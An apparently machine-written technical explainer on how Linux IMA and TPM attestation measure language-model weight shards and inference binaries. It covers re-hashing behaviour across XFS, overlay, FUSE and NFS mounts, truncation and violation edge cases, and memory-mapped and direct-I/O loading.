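# Linux IMA policies for measuring model weight files and inference binaries

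## What does IMA record, and why can a remote party trust it?

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is the part of the Linux kernel that hashes files as programs open or execute them and keeps the hashes in an ordered list. A hash, or digest, is a short, fixed-length number that an algorithm such as SHA-256 computes from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the digest, and there is no known practical way to build a different file with the same SHA-256 digest. On a machine with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds its own signing keys, IMA also feeds every new entry into one of the chip's registers. A remote party, the verifier, can then request the list and a signed statement about the register, and check the list against the statement.

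The Linux kernel documentation (2008) describes IMA as a list of hashes of "executables and other sensitive system files". The kernel treats a language model's weights like any other file, so IMA covers them too. IMA's behaviour differs between kernel releases, and several parts of it changed during 2026. The newest release, Linux 7.3, came out on 18 October 2026, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

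For example, a server might run a language model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB, which the publisher splits into 30 files, called shards, of about 4.7 GB each. The same directory, `/srv/models/m70b`, also holds about ten small files, including the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes; the configuration; the chat template, which puts a user's message in the format the model expects; and an index that maps each part of the model to its shard. When the inference server (the program that answers requests with the model) starts, it opens all 40 or so files.

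Several people might want evidence of which files it opened. A customer who pays for this model cannot easily tell from the answers whether the operator loaded it or a cheaper, compressed version. An auditor who ran safety tests on one set of weights wants to know that the same bytes are in production. The operator wants to know if an intruder has replaced a shard or edited the chat template, since editing the template can change the model's behaviour without touching the weights. In each case, the verifier compares the digests in the list with a list of approved ones. The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* gives this comparison as the purpose of measurement. Here the approved list contains forty digests, taken from the publisher or from the auditor's own copy. A digest that matches none of them shows that some file differs, but not how, because nobody can recover a file's contents from its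 digest.

### The policy, the hooks and the measurement list

The kernel calls IMA at fixed points called hooks. It uses the hook `BPRM_CHECK` when the server program starts, `MMAP_CHECK` when the program maps a shared library for execution, and `FILE_CHECK` when the program opens a shard. At each hook, IMA checks the policy, an ordered set of rules that pair an action with conditions such as the hook, the user or the filesystem. If a rule with the action `measure` applies, IMA hashes the file and appends a record to the measurement list. Without a policy, IMA measures no files. A kernel that boots without the `ima_policy` option gets no built-in rules from that option, and IMA doesn't record the shards unless the operator loads rules later.

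Programs with sufficient privileges can read the list as text or in binary form under `/sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima/`. The IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* estimates that a reasonable policy produces about 5,000 records at boot and up to 100,000 over time, so forty model files add few records by comparison.

IMA hashes a file when a program first accesses it. The kernel represents each file with an inode, which records the file's size, owner and data location, but not its name. It keeps file contents it has read from disk in memory, in the page cache, so that it need not read them from disk again. A memory mapping makes a file appear as a range of addresses in a process's memory, and the kernel fills in each page when the process first accesses it. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* puts later changes in memory, including changes to a mapped file, outside the threats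 that IMA detects.

### Measuring, appraising and auditing

A `measure` rule makes the open wait while the kernel computes the file's hash, but it never blocks access, so openEuler's guide, *Kernel Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)*, calls this mode "a passive observer". If an intruder changes a few bytes in shard 17, the server still loads the altered shard, and the measurement list gains a record with an unexpected digest. The change is detected only when a verifier checks the list.

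An `appraise` rule can stop a file from loading. IMA compares the file with a hash or signature stored in its `security.ima` metadata, and if the check fails, the open returns "Permission denied". This works locally, without a TPM or a verifier. In enforce mode with a read and write policy, the kernel updates a stored hash after a program writes to the file, so checking a hash would accept an intruder's edit on the running server and catch only a change made offline. Checking a signature catches both kinds of change, as long as the signing key is not on the machine.

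An `audit` rule writes the digest to the system's audit log, along with the process, user and command that triggered the rule, which an ordinary measurement record doesn't include. But IMA does not feed the audit log into the TPM, so an intruder with root access can rewrite a local copy of it. An operator may use all three actions on the same file, though a remote verifier relies on measurement.

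### One record, field by field

With the default format, the text version of the list shows shard 17 as a single line (hexadecimal digits left out):

```
10 <template digest> ima-ng sha256:<file digest> /srv/models/m70b/model-00017-of-00030.safetensors
```

The ending `.safetensors` marks a common file format for weights. The order of the fields follows the Linux kernel documentation's *dm ima*.

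| Field | In this record | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PCR number | `10` | The TPM register, or Platform Configuration Register, for this record; 10 is the default |
| Template digest | 40 hexadecimal digits | A SHA-1 hash over the file digest and the path together |
| Template name | `ima-ng` | The format of the fields that follow |
| File digest | `sha256:` and 64 hexadecimal digits | The hash algorithm and the hash of the whole file |
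| Path | `/srv/models/…` | The path by which the kernel reached the file |

A template determines which fields a record contains. The Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Template Management Mechanism* lists `ima-ng` as the default. Some of the other templates it lists add the file's signature or mark whether the digest comes from fs-verity, which hashes files differently.

The file digest identifies the shard's contents and is the same on every machine that holds an identical copy, so it is the value to look up in the approved list. The template digest identifies the record. Moving the shard to another directory changes the template digest but not the file digest.

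The kernel computes the template digest by hashing the fields, each preceded by its length (Zohar and Hall, *ima_crypto.c*, Linux 7.1). For shard 17, the digest field takes 40 bytes (the text `sha256:`, a zero byte and 32 bytes of hash) and the path takes 50, including a final zero byte. The two four-byte lengths bring the input to 98 bytes. The complete record in the original binary list takes 136 bytes, and forty such records describe the 140 GB model in less than 6 KB.

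The path is weaker evidence than the file digest because it may go through a link and so may not show where the file is actually stored. The IMA documentation recommends using the path mainly to trace an error after a digest fails to match.

A TPM can keep several banks, which are parallel sets of registers that each use a different hash algorithm. The kernel computes a template digest for each bank, but for a long time the measurement list showed only the SHA-1 digest. A Linux kernel commit added a separate list file for each bank, such as `ascii_runtime_measurements_sha256`, and kept the old file names as links to the SHA-1 versions. The Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/security/integrity/ima/ima_template_lib.c* places that change in version 6.10. On older kernels, a verifier that uses the SHA-256 bank has to compute the digest from the record's other fields. It should do so on newer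 kernels too, because an attacker could otherwise alter the file digest without changing the template digest.

### Replaying the list

Software cannot write a value of its choice into PCR 10. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM joins the old value to a new digest and stores the hash of the two:

```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old || template digest)
```

Here `H` is the bank's hash function and `||` means that one string of bytes follows the other. Let `P0` be the value of the register before the server opens its first two shards, and let `t1` and `t2` be the template digests of their records. The kernel's two extends give

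```
P1 = H(P0 || t1)
P2 = H(P1 || t2) = H(H(P0 || t1) || t2)
```

The verifier receives the list, recomputes `t1` and `t2` from the records, and repeats the calculation. If the result matches the `P2` that the TPM signed, the list is intact.

Suppose shard 1 was the wrong file and the operator wants to hide this. If the operator deletes the first record, the verifier computes `H(P0 || t2)`. If the operator replaces the file digest with the approved one, the template digest changes to `t1'` and the verifier computes `H(H(P0 || t1') || t2)`. Neither result equals `P2` unless the operator can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Swapping the records also fails, because the result depends on the order of the extends.

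The operator also can't adjust the register to match the forged list. The TPM can change the register from `P2` only to a value of the form `H(P2 || x)`, and finding an `x` that produces a chosen value means inverting the hash function. A hardware restart resets PCR 10 to zero, but it also restarts the list, and the server must open its shards again. Starting a new kernel through kexec skips the hardware restart and leaves the register unchanged, so the verifier also needs the old kernel's records.

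The replay has one exception. If a program opens a measured file for reading while another has it open for writing, the hash may not match what the reader gets. IMA then adds a violation, a record whose template digest is all zeros, but extends the register with a digest of all one bits. The verifier has to make the same substitution in its replay.

Because the check relies on the register, the list can be stored anywhere. In Linux 6.19, the kernel never removes a record before the next boot, according to the comments in *ima_queue.c* (Hallyn, Sailer and Zohar). Linux 7.2 added staging, a mechanism that moves records out of the list so that the kernel can free the memory (Zohar (2026), in *[GIT PULL] integrity*). The Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete* argues that this does not weaken security, since the TPM still protects the integrity of the records. That holds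 only if some program saves the removed records, because a verifier needs them to replay the list from the start.

### The quote and the measured boot

The signed statement is called a quote. The verifier sends a fresh random number, which the TPM signs together with a digest of the selected registers, so the operator cannot answer with an old quote. The verifier must also know that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, usually through a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer.

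The TPM may produce a quote while IMA is still recording files. In the Linux 6.19 code, the kernel appends each record to the list before extending the register, holding one lock for both steps. The list therefore contains every record the quote covers and may end with newer ones, which are not a sign of tampering. The IMA documentation tells verifiers to replay the list until the result matches the quote and to set aside the remaining records for the next check.

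All this protects records that the kernel has already made. It does nothing against a modified kernel that extends the approved digest for shard 17 while it loads a different file. The verifier therefore has to check the kernel first, and the first record in the list, `boot_aggregate`, ties the two together. During a measured boot, the firmware and the boot loader extend digests of each stage into PCRs 0 to 9 before that stage runs. IMA reads those registers when it starts and records a hash of them:

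```
boot_aggregate = H(PCR0 || PCR1 || ... || PCR9)
```

In a SHA-1 bank, `boot_aggregate` covers only PCRs 0 to 7. For other banks, Linux 5.8 added PCRs 8 and 9 through Drocco's patch, *Include PCRs 8 & 9 in per TPM 2.0 bank boot_aggregate calculation*. These two registers typically hold the kernel's command line and the kernel image. A verifier that requests a quote over PCRs 0 to 10 can compare the boot registers with known good values and recompute `boot_aggregate` to confirm that the measurement list began on that boot of that kernel.

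On some machines the TPM driver is not ready when IMA starts, and IMA then runs without the TPM. A Linux kernel (2026) commit of 4 August added an option to start IMA later, and another gave the first record a distinct name when this happens, so that a verifier can recognise it. In the mailing-list thread *[PATCH] ima*, a developer reported that starting late skipped about 30 records on an IBM PowerVM system.

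The verifier also needs to know which policy was in force, because a missing record for shard 17 could mean that nobody opened the file or that no rule covered it. The built-in policy `tcb` measures policy files as the kernel loads them, but an operator who wrote rules directly into the kernel's policy interface could change the policy without leaving a record. Two further commits of 4 August 2026 close this gap by measuring both the text the operator writes and the resulting policy, provided the active rules call for those measurements.

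If a virtual machine has no physical TPM, the host can supply a virtual one that performs the same extends and quotes in software. The list is then only as trustworthy as whoever controls that software and its signing key. In the Linux 6.19 code by Hallyn and colleagues, IMA still keeps the list but skips the extend if the machine has no TPM device. A remote party then has no TPM quote to check the list against.

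## When is a weight file hashed, and when is it hashed again?

IMA hashes a shard when it is first opened and records in kernel memory that the file has been measured. It skips the hash on later opens as long as that record remains valid, so if a server process restarts ten times between reboots, IMA normally hashes its 140 GB of weights only once. The filesystem and kernel version determine when the kernel discards the record. With some combinations, the kernel discards it at every open, and with others, it keeps the record even after the file has changed.

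### From open() to the record

One function, `process_measurement()`, handles file opens, program starts and executable mappings alike. Debian's *ima_main.c*, the source file that Debian ships with Linux 6.19.6, contains it in full. When the server opens shard 17, the calls nest like this:

```
open("/srv/models/m70b/model-00017-of-00030.safetensors")
  security_file_post_open()
    ima_file_check()                  the FILE_CHECK hook
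      process_measurement()
        ima_get_action()              look up the policy
        ima_inode_get()               find IMA's notes on this inode
        ima_rdwr_violation_check()    look for conflicting readers and writers
        ima_collect_measurement()     hash the whole file
        ima_store_measurement()       add the record, extend the PCR
```

The hook runs after the kernel has opened the file but before the program can use it. If no policy is active, or if the file is a directory or a device, the function returns immediately. Otherwise it checks the rules to determine which actions to take and which PCR and template to use. If a `measure` rule covers the file, the function fetches the state that IMA keeps for the inode, or creates an empty state at the first open. It locks that state and checks whether an earlier measurement is still valid. At the first open there is none,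 so the kernel reads the whole shard, computes the digest, adds the record and releases the lock.

The kernel hashes the whole file, even if the program reads only a small part of it. A tool that opens shard 17 to read a few kilobytes of header still waits while the kernel hashes all 4.7 GB.

Each inode has its own lock. If two worker processes open the same shard at the same moment, the second waits for the first to finish hashing it and then uses that result. Workers that open different shards don't wait for each other at this step.

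Just before hashing a file, the kernel reads its `security.ima` metadata. If that contains a digest or signature, IMA uses the same hash algorithm; otherwise it uses the system default, which the boot option `ima_hash=` can change. For example, if someone has signed shard 17 with SHA-512, its record begins with `sha512:`, and a verifier whose approved list has only SHA-256 digests will find no match.

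Under a `measure` rule, a file opens even when the measurement fails. If the disk returns a read error during hashing, or the kernel can't allocate memory for its tracking data, the kernel skips the record. It tries again the next time the file is opened. A failed measurement is therefore another possible reason for a missing record.

### The "already measured" flag

The notes on an inode include one bit for each PCR, which the kernel sets once it has recorded the file in that register. If the bit is set at the next open, the function drops the `measure` action and, if no other action is due, returns without reading the file. The second open still requires the policy lookup and two short locks, but this work does not grow with the size of the shard.

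The flag belongs to the inode, so IMA doesn't hash or record the shard again when a second server process opens it, or when a process opens it through a different path, such as a hard link. A copy of the shard has a new inode, so IMA measures it as a new file.

One record for shard 17 therefore means that some program opened the file with those contents at least once since boot, but a verifier can't tell from the list whether the server loaded the model once or fifty times. If the server opens its shards before the operator loads the rule, the kernel measures them only when some program opens them again.

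### What makes the kernel hash a file again

A file is usually hashed again because a program has written to it. When the last program with the file open for writing closes it, the kernel runs `ima_check_last_writer()`. In Linux 6.19, this function gets the file's change cookie from the filesystem, a number that should differ after every change to the file. If the cookie differs from the one IMA saved before hashing, the kernel clears the measured flag and hashes the file again at the next open. If a program opens a shard for writing and closes it without changing anything, the cookie and the flag normally stay the same.

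Some filesystems report no cookie, in which case the 6.19 code assumes that the file has changed. This behavior goes back to a patch by Hauer, who noted that IMA had measured each file only once on filesystems without a version counter and missed every later change.

The kernel also loses the flag when it evicts the inode from memory, because it frees IMA's cached data with it. Eviction can happen when memory runs low, and always happens at an unmount or reboot. An inode stays in memory while a process has the file open or mapped, so eviction affects models that sit idle between runs. The next load hashes every shard whose inode was evicted, though the kernel normally omits a record that duplicates an earlier one.

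Writing a new signature into `security.ima` also clears the flag, so an operator who signs forty model files in place should expect the next start to hash all of them. Changing a file's owner or permissions resets only the appraisal results and doesn't cause a `measure` rule to hash the file again.

When a program opens a file for reading on an ordinary local filesystem, the kernel relies on having detected the last writer closing the file, instead of comparing the current cookie with the saved one. This works as long as every write goes through the same kernel.

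### FUSE and network mounts

Operators often keep models in a shared store and mount it on each server. Many tools that present a cloud storage bucket as a directory use FUSE, the kernel interface for filesystems that run as ordinary programs. The kernel can't tell whether such a program will return the same bytes on the next read, so FUSE sets the flag `SB_I_IMA_UNVERIFIABLE_SIGNATURE` on its mounts. On these mounts, `process_measurement()` clears a file's measured flag at every open. Each time the server opens a shard, IMA must therefore read and hash the whole shard through the FUSE program, perhaps over the network, before the server gets its first byte.

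The code makes an exception for mounts that an unprivileged user has created, for example inside a container with its own user namespace. These mounts carry a second mark, `SB_I_UNTRUSTED_MOUNTER`, and the measured flag on their files survives from one open to the next. A user who controls a FUSE program could therefore supply the approved weights for the first open and different ones later, and IMA would not hash the file again until something else cleared the flag. For the records to be reliable, the policy has to keep model files off such mounts.

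`process_measurement()` treats files on a network filesystem such as NFS like local ones, unless the filesystem sets the FUSE mark. The kernel therefore waits for a local writer to close a file before measuring it again. If another machine overwrites shard 17 on the file server, there is no local writer, so the client may fetch the new contents and pass them to the inference server while the measured flag and the old record stay in place. A new shard renamed over the old one gets a new inode and a new measurement, so this gap affects only files edited in place. Copying the model to a local disk before serving it closes the gap, because the copy's writes go through the kernel that measures it.

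To check whether IMA re-evaluates files on a particular mount, an operator can add an `audit` rule for those files. The kernel clears its "already audited" flag together with the measured flag, so the audit log gains a line each time IMA evaluates a file again. The measurement list doesn't show this because it leaves out duplicates.

### Overlays and the XFS regression

Programs in a container usually access files through an overlay, a filesystem that stacks a writable upper layer on read-only lower layers. A model built into the container image sits in a lower layer. If a program in the container modifies the model, the overlay copies the file to the upper layer. The server opens an inode in the overlay, but the data belongs to a separate inode below it, known in the source code as the real inode.

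A process on the host can change the lower file without going through the overlay. Watching for the last writer can miss that change, so the kernel compares versions at every open on a stacked filesystem. The patch *Record i_version of real_inode for change detection* (Berger, 2024) saves the real inode's version number for files the overlay has not yet copied. If the device, inode number or version differs from what IMA saved, the kernel clears the measured flag.

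IMA used to read the version number, `i_version`, directly from a counter in the inode. Since the 2023 patch *IMA: use vfs_getattr_nosec to get the i_version*, when IMA hashes a file, it gets the change cookie from the filesystem and saves that instead. The comparison on stacked filesystems still read the counter, but the two values matched as long as the filesystem reported its counter as the cookie.

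In Linux 6.13, XFS, a common filesystem for large servers, stopped reporting a change cookie and moved to multigrain timestamps. XFS increases its counter whenever it logs a change to the inode, including the access time update after a read. Jeff Layton, who worked on the new timestamps, explained in the thread *Fallback to a ctime guard without i_version updates* (Zohar, 2026) that this made the counter unsuitable for detecting changes to a file. *Detect changes to files via kstat changes rather than i_version* (Layton, 2026) describes how the new timestamps work: a program that checks a file, writes to it and checks it again always gets two different values for the change time, or ctime.

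IMA did not use the ctime. It requested the cookie, received none, and saved zero. The next time the file was opened through an overlay, IMA compared that zero with the counter in the XFS inode, found a difference, and hashed the file again. It then saved zero again, so it rehashed the file at every later open.

Frederick Lawler of Cloudflare found the problem and posted a first patch in December 2025. *Fallback to ctime check for FS without kstat.change_cookie* (Lawler, 2026) includes his test script, which puts a small program on an XFS disk, lays an overlay with an in-memory upper layer (tmpfs) on top, and runs the program three times under an `audit` rule. A correct kernel writes one audit line, and the test fails if it finds more. According to Lawler, IMA behaves normally again once a write has moved the file to the tmpfs layer, because tmpfs still reports a cookie. If both layers use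 XFS, the repeated hashing continues.

The developers disagreed at first about how serious this was. In the request for comments on the same patch, Lawler (2025) wrote that IMA could no longer track file versions correctly, which might have meant missed changes. Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, replied that the kernel did detect changes in limited testing, and asked what problem Lawler was seeing. According to a later version of the patch, the kernel would compare zero with zero on some stacked filesystems and notice nothing. Roberto Sassu of Huawei tested this with two XFS filesystems under an overlay, and reported in reply to Lawler (2026), *Make integrity_inode_attrs_changed() call into vfs*, that the kernel still detected changes to the lower file. The 6.19 code is consistent with Sassu's result, since it treats a file as changed whenever the lower filesystem doesn't maintain a counter.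 On XFS, the regression wasted time but did not hide altered files.

### Two repairs: ctime or i_version

Lawler proposed that IMA use the ctime wherever the cookie is missing. The first versions combined seconds and nanoseconds into one number with an exclusive-or, and Sassu objected in reply to the January version that two different times could then give the same value. By February, Lawler's *Use kstat.ctime as a fallback for change detection* (2026) stored the full time in nanoseconds. Layton supported the design and called the cookie with ctime as a fallback the "gold standard".

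Zohar wanted a smaller change that the maintainers could also apply to older kernels. Zohar blamed the 2023 IMA patch rather than XFS, because reading the counter directly "still worked". Zohar's patch uses the cookie if the filesystem reports one and otherwise reads the counter in the real inode. If a filesystem has neither, IMA assumes the file changed. Lawler reviewed and tested this version, and Linux 7.1 includes it.

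On 7.1, the kernel can occasionally rehash an unchanged file on XFS, because the XFS counter still rises when a read updates the access time. Mounting the disk with the `noatime` option prevents those updates. Using the ctime instead would avoid the extra hash on XFS, but most filesystems don't yet have multigrain timestamps. Layton puts the resolution of their ctime at about one jiffy, a tick of the kernel's timer that lasts between one and ten milliseconds. Two writes within one tick could leave the same ctime, and IMA might miss the second. For evidence meant for a remote verifier, an unnecessary hash is better than a missed change.

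The table shows when the kernel hashes an unchanged shard again after the first measurement, as long as its inode stays in memory.

| Where the shard is, and what happened | Linux 6.12 | Linux 6.13 to 7.0 | Linux 7.1 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| XFS, no overlay; a program opens it for reading | No | No | No |
| XFS, no overlay; a program opened it for writing and closed it unchanged | Usually not | At the next open | Usually not |
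| Overlay with XFS as the lower layer; a program opens it for reading | Usually not | At every open | Usually not |

The answer is "usually not" rather than "no" because some reads update the access time. Zohar also marked the fix for the stable series, so some later builds of the older kernels may contain it.

The case in the third row causes the most hashing for the 140 GB model. Suppose an operator builds the model into a container image on a host with XFS and Linux 6.18 without the repair, and the server starts eight worker processes that each open all 30 shards. The kernel hashes 8 × 140 = 1,120 GB when 140 GB would be enough. Workers that open the same shard at the same time also have to wait for each other, because each hash holds the lock on that inode. The measurement list looks normal, and the operator notices only a slow start.

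Keeping the model in a host directory and bind-mounting it into the container avoids this on any kernel, because the server opens the XFS inode instead of an overlay inode. The first two rows then apply, and few programs open finished weight files for writing.

### Truncation without a writer

Until August 2026, a program could use `truncate()` to change a measured file without clearing the flag. This system call sets the length of the file at a given path. The caller needs write permission but never opens the file, so no writer closes it and the last-writer check doesn't run.

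An intruder could apply this to shard 17 twice, first to cut off the last gigabyte and then to restore the original length. The kernel fills the restored part with zeros. A loader that checks only the file's size and the header at its start accepts the result, because both are unchanged. On a local disk, the measured flag is still set at the next open, so the measurement list shows only the approved digest.

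The public entry for this flaw, *CVE-2026-74592* (Linux kernel, 2026), rates its severity at 8.1 out of 10. According to its scoring notes, a user with write access to a folder that the server shares through ksmbd, the kernel's own file-sharing service, can also truncate files there over the network. This remote route matters for a machine that both stores models for others and serves them.

Zohar's fix, *Instantiate file_truncate and path_truncate hooks*, clears the flags as soon as a program requests a truncation, so IMA hashes the file again at the next open. It entered the kernel just before the release of Linux 7.2, through *Merge tag 'integrity-v7.2-rc7'*. The flaw affects releases from 2.6.30 onwards, and the CVE entry lists it as fixed in 6.12.104, 6.18.45, 7.1.9 and 7.2, and in later releases of those series.

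Soon afterwards syzbot, an automated kernel tester, reported a possible deadlock in the new code. Lawler (2026), in *possible deadlock in ima_file_truncate*, reproduced a similar warning on 7.2-rc4 without the patch, so the truncation hooks did not cause it. The chain of locks includes configfs, a pseudo filesystem for configuring kernel features, and Zohar replied that IMA should not measure configfs files at all. A rule that covers only the filesystem holding the models does not apply to configfs files.

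### Violations: a shard that changes while it is open

The measured flag deals with changes made between one open and the next. If someone writes to the file while the server is reading it, IMA records a violation.

The 6.19 source distinguishes two cases. If a program already has the file open for writing when a reader opens it, the cause is `open_writers`, and the hash may describe a half-written file. If a program opens the file for writing while a reader has it open, the cause is `ToMToU`, short for "time of measure, time of use". The hash was right when the kernel computed it, but the reader may get different bytes later. The cause appears in the audit log but not in the measurement list record.

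A download that is still running when the server starts can produce both:

1. The download tool opens shard 17 for writing and has saved 3 GB of 4.7 GB when the server opens the file. The kernel records an `open_writers` violation. It then hashes what is there and records a digest that matches nothing on the approved list.
2. The tool finishes and closes the file. It was the last writer and the file has changed, so the kernel clears the measured flag.
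3. The server fails to load the incomplete shard and opens it again. The kernel hashes all 4.7 GB and adds a record with the approved digest.
4. The tool checks its work, finds a damaged block and opens the file for writing again while the server still has it open. The kernel records a `ToMToU` violation.

After the fourth step, the list contains the approved digest, but the server may be reading repaired bytes, damaged bytes or a mixture. Opening the file again after the tool has closed it produces a fresh digest, but that digest doesn't show what the server read in the meantime, and the violation stays in the replay until the next reboot.

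The download tool doesn't need its own rule. If a `measure` rule covers the reader's open, IMA marks the inode, and any later open for writing triggers the violation, whichever user the writer runs as. According to comments in the source, running programs don't need this check because the kernel blocks execution of a file that is open for writing and blocks writes to a file that is running.

Busy files used to fill the measurement list with repeated violations, but two patches in Linux 6.15 (2025) limit them. After recording an `open_writers` violation for a file, the kernel now records no more of them until the last writer has closed it. After a `ToMToU` violation, it doesn't record another until the file is next opened for a measured read. If eight workers open shard 17 during the download, the list gains one violation, where older kernels added eight. The number of violations is therefore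 a poor measure of how many processes read the file in an uncertain state.

A download tool avoids both kinds of violation if it writes to a temporary name, closes the file and renames it only when the download is complete. The server then never opens an inode that another process is still writing. If the new file replaces an older version of the shard, a server that is already running keeps reading the old inode, and IMA measures the new one from scratch at the next open.

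## Are weights measured when they are memory-mapped or loaded by a fast path?

IMA measures memory-mapped weights through the `FILE_CHECK` hook when the loader opens the file, just as it does for weights loaded with ordinary reads. A `measure func=MMAP_CHECK` rule used instead would record the server's shared libraries but none of the 30 shards, because `MMAP_CHECK` covers only executable mappings. Among faster loading methods, direct I/O can leave a record without a usable digest, and loading weights over the network leaves no record.

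### What MMAP_CHECK covers

A program that maps a file tells the kernel whether it will read, write or execute the pages. The Linux man-pages' *mmap(2)* lists the flags for this, which include `PROT_READ`, `PROT_WRITE` and `PROT_EXEC`. Weights are data, so a loader has no reason to request `PROT_EXEC`.

The function `ima_file_mmap()` runs at every mapping. In Debian's source for Linux 6.19.6, it works like this:

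```
no file behind the mapping       return
program requested PROT_EXEC      process_measurement(), MMAP_CHECK_REQPROT
kernel will apply PROT_EXEC      process_measurement(), MMAP_CHECK
otherwise                        return
```

There are two hooks because the protection a program requests can differ from the one the kernel applies. For example, the kernel makes every readable mapping executable for some old programs. With a normal read-only mapping, the function returns without consulting the policy. This is true whether the mapping is shared or private, and adding `PROT_WRITE` doesn't change it.

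If a program later makes the mapping executable, IMA can't hash the file at that point, because the kernel would have to take its locks in the wrong order. IMA can refuse the change, but only under an `appraise` rule.

The default policy in the Linux kernel's `/sys/kernel/security/*/ima/policy` (2008) has a rule for mapped files, under the older name `FILE_MMAP`. The rule's condition, `mask=MAY_EXEC`, limits it to files mapped as executable, so it does not measure weights.

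### The open comes before the mapping

A loader that maps shard 17 makes system calls like these (simplified, with IMA's part indented):

```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "/srv/models/m70b/model-00017-of-00030.safetensors", O_RDONLY) = 7
        FILE_CHECK: hash all 4.7 GB, add the record, extend PCR 10
fstat(7, ...) = 0
mmap(NULL, 4700000000, PROT_READ, MAP_SHARED, 7, 0) = 0x7f2a40000000
        ima_file_mmap(): no PROT_EXEC, so nothing to do
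close(7) = 0
```

When the loader opens a weight file covered by a `measure` rule for `FILE_CHECK`, IMA adds the record to the measurement list before the loader calls `mmap()`. Memory-mapped weights need no additional rule.

llama.cpp, which runs models on CPUs as well as GPUs, follows the same order. Its GGUF format can hold the weights, tokenizer and chat template in one file, so a single digest can cover all three.

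The server's mapping holds its own reference to the file, which `close()` does not remove, according to GNU's *13.8 Memory-mapped I/O*. The kernel therefore counts shard 17 as open for reading as long as any part of it stays mapped. If another program opens the shard for writing while it is mapped, IMA can still record a violation.

### What happens to lazy loading

The kernel loads a memory-mapped file page by page, so a program can normally start work before the kernel has read the whole file. A `measure` rule removes this advantage at the first open. In the Linux 6.18.5 code by Zohar and Hall, the kernel by default reads the file from start to end, one page (usually 4,096 bytes) at a time, before `openat()` returns. For shard 17, this takes about 1.15 million reads.

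This matters most when a process needs only part of the model. Suppose an operator splits the 70-billion-parameter model across two machines, and the server on each one opens all 30 shards but loads only half the tensors. Each machine then hashes 140 GB to load 70 GB.

The reads for hashing leave the file's pages in the page cache. If the machine has enough free memory, the mapping uses those same pages, and the disk delivers each byte only once. On a machine with 64 GB of memory, if a loader opens all 30 shards (140 GB) before it uses any of them, the kernel evicts the early shards while hashing the later ones, and the loader has to read them from disk again. A loader that finishes with each shard before it opens the next needs only about 4.7 GB of cache at a time.

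Justine (2023), who worked on llama.cpp's move from ordinary reads to `mmap()`, reported that the change made LLaMA load 100 times faster and use half as much memory. The gain comes partly from using the kernel's cached pages directly instead of copying them. The first load after a boot has to wait while IMA hashes the file. Later loads keep the full benefit as long as the measured flag is still set and the pages remain in memory.

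Current llama.cpp versions don't rely entirely on lazy loading. According to a 2026 llama.cpp commit, the loader requests that the kernel fill the whole mapping in advance and read the whole file ahead. This suits a file whose contents the loader copies once into other buffers. The commit adds an option for a model that keeps a 26.8 GiB table in main memory and reads only 16 pieces of it per token, each 90 to 170 bytes. Without the option, the whole table is cached even though only about 4% of its contents are used. On a machine with a `measure` rule, the option can reduce cache use while the model runs, but the kernel still reads the entire table once to hash it.

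### Pages that the kernel reads again

The digest covers the bytes that the kernel read when the file was opened. When memory runs low, the kernel can drop an unmodified page of a mapped file, since the disk still holds a copy, and read it from disk again when the server next accesses it. IMA doesn't check the page again, because the hooks listed in Debian's source include ones for opens, mappings and protection changes, but none for reading a page.

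IMA can normally detect when a program on the same machine changes the file through the filesystem, because the program must open the file for writing. It can miss changes made below the filesystem, such as when an intruder with root access writes directly to the disk device, a storage server returns different data for the same block, or a drive fails. The inference server may then use altered weights while the measurement list still shows the approved digest for shard 17.

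How long this risk lasts depends on where the model runs. A GPU server that copies its weights into GPU memory and then releases the mapping depends on the disk only until the copy is complete. A server that runs the model on the CPU may use the mapping for weeks.

An operator can reduce the risk by giving the machine enough memory for the whole model and locking the mapped pages, which loads them all into memory and stops the kernel from evicting them. The header file in Hugging Face's *llama mmap* shows that llama.cpp has a component for locking memory. However, if some pages left the cache after the hash, the kernel reads them from disk again for the lock, and IMA doesn't check those reads. To check every read from disk, the operator needs fs-verity, which verifies each block as the kernel loads it.

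### Ordinary reads and the defaults of common servers

A loader that calls `read()` instead of `mmap()` leaves the same record, because it opens the file in the same way. Once the loader has copied the contents into its own memory, evictions from the page cache don't affect that copy, but the kernel could still evict a page after hashing the file and before the loader reads it.

llama.cpp memory-maps its weights by default, and its header leaves direct I/O off unless the calling code requests it. The GPU inference servers vLLM and SGLang also mapped safetensors files by default in their 2025 releases. vLLM's `eager` loading strategy and SGLang's `--weight-loader-disable-mmap` option switch to ordinary reads. Switching between mapping and ordinary reads does not change the contents of IMA's measurement list.

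Defaults can change from one release to the next, so an operator should check the version in use. One way is to start the server once under `strace`, a tool that prints a program's system calls:

```
strace -f -e trace=openat,openat2,mmap,memfd_create <server command>
```

The relevant lines in the `strace` output are those that open weight files, along with any `O_DIRECT` flags they contain. A loader can also open files through io_uring, an interface that submits requests to the kernel in batches, and `strace` doesn't show those opens. The IMA hook still runs for them, so the measurement list is the better guide in that case.

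### Direct I/O: a record without a digest

A program that opens a file with the `O_DIRECT` flag requests that the kernel move data between the disk and the program's memory without going through the page cache. Loaders use this flag because they often need each byte of the weights only once. NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage moves data from storage into GPU memory without a copy in main memory. Loaders that use it usually open the weight files with `O_DIRECT`.

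If the server opens shard 17 this way and no earlier measurement is valid, the kernel takes these steps:

1. The `FILE_CHECK` hook runs as usual, and the kernel finds the `measure` rule.
2. The kernel fills the space for the digest with zeros, as the 6.18.9 code by Zohar (2008), in *ima_api.c*, shows.
3. The hashing function finds `O_DIRECT` among the flags and returns an error before it reads any data.
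4. The kernel keeps the zeros, adds a record and extends the PCR, but it doesn't set the measured flag.

The resulting record looks like this, with most of its 64 zeros left out:

```
10 <template digest> ima-ng sha256:0000...0000 /srv/models/m70b/model-00017-of-00030.safetensors
```

The record shows that a program tried to open a file at this path, but it shows nothing about the file's contents. The record is not a violation, because only the file digest is zero. The template digest is normal, and the verifier replays it like any other.

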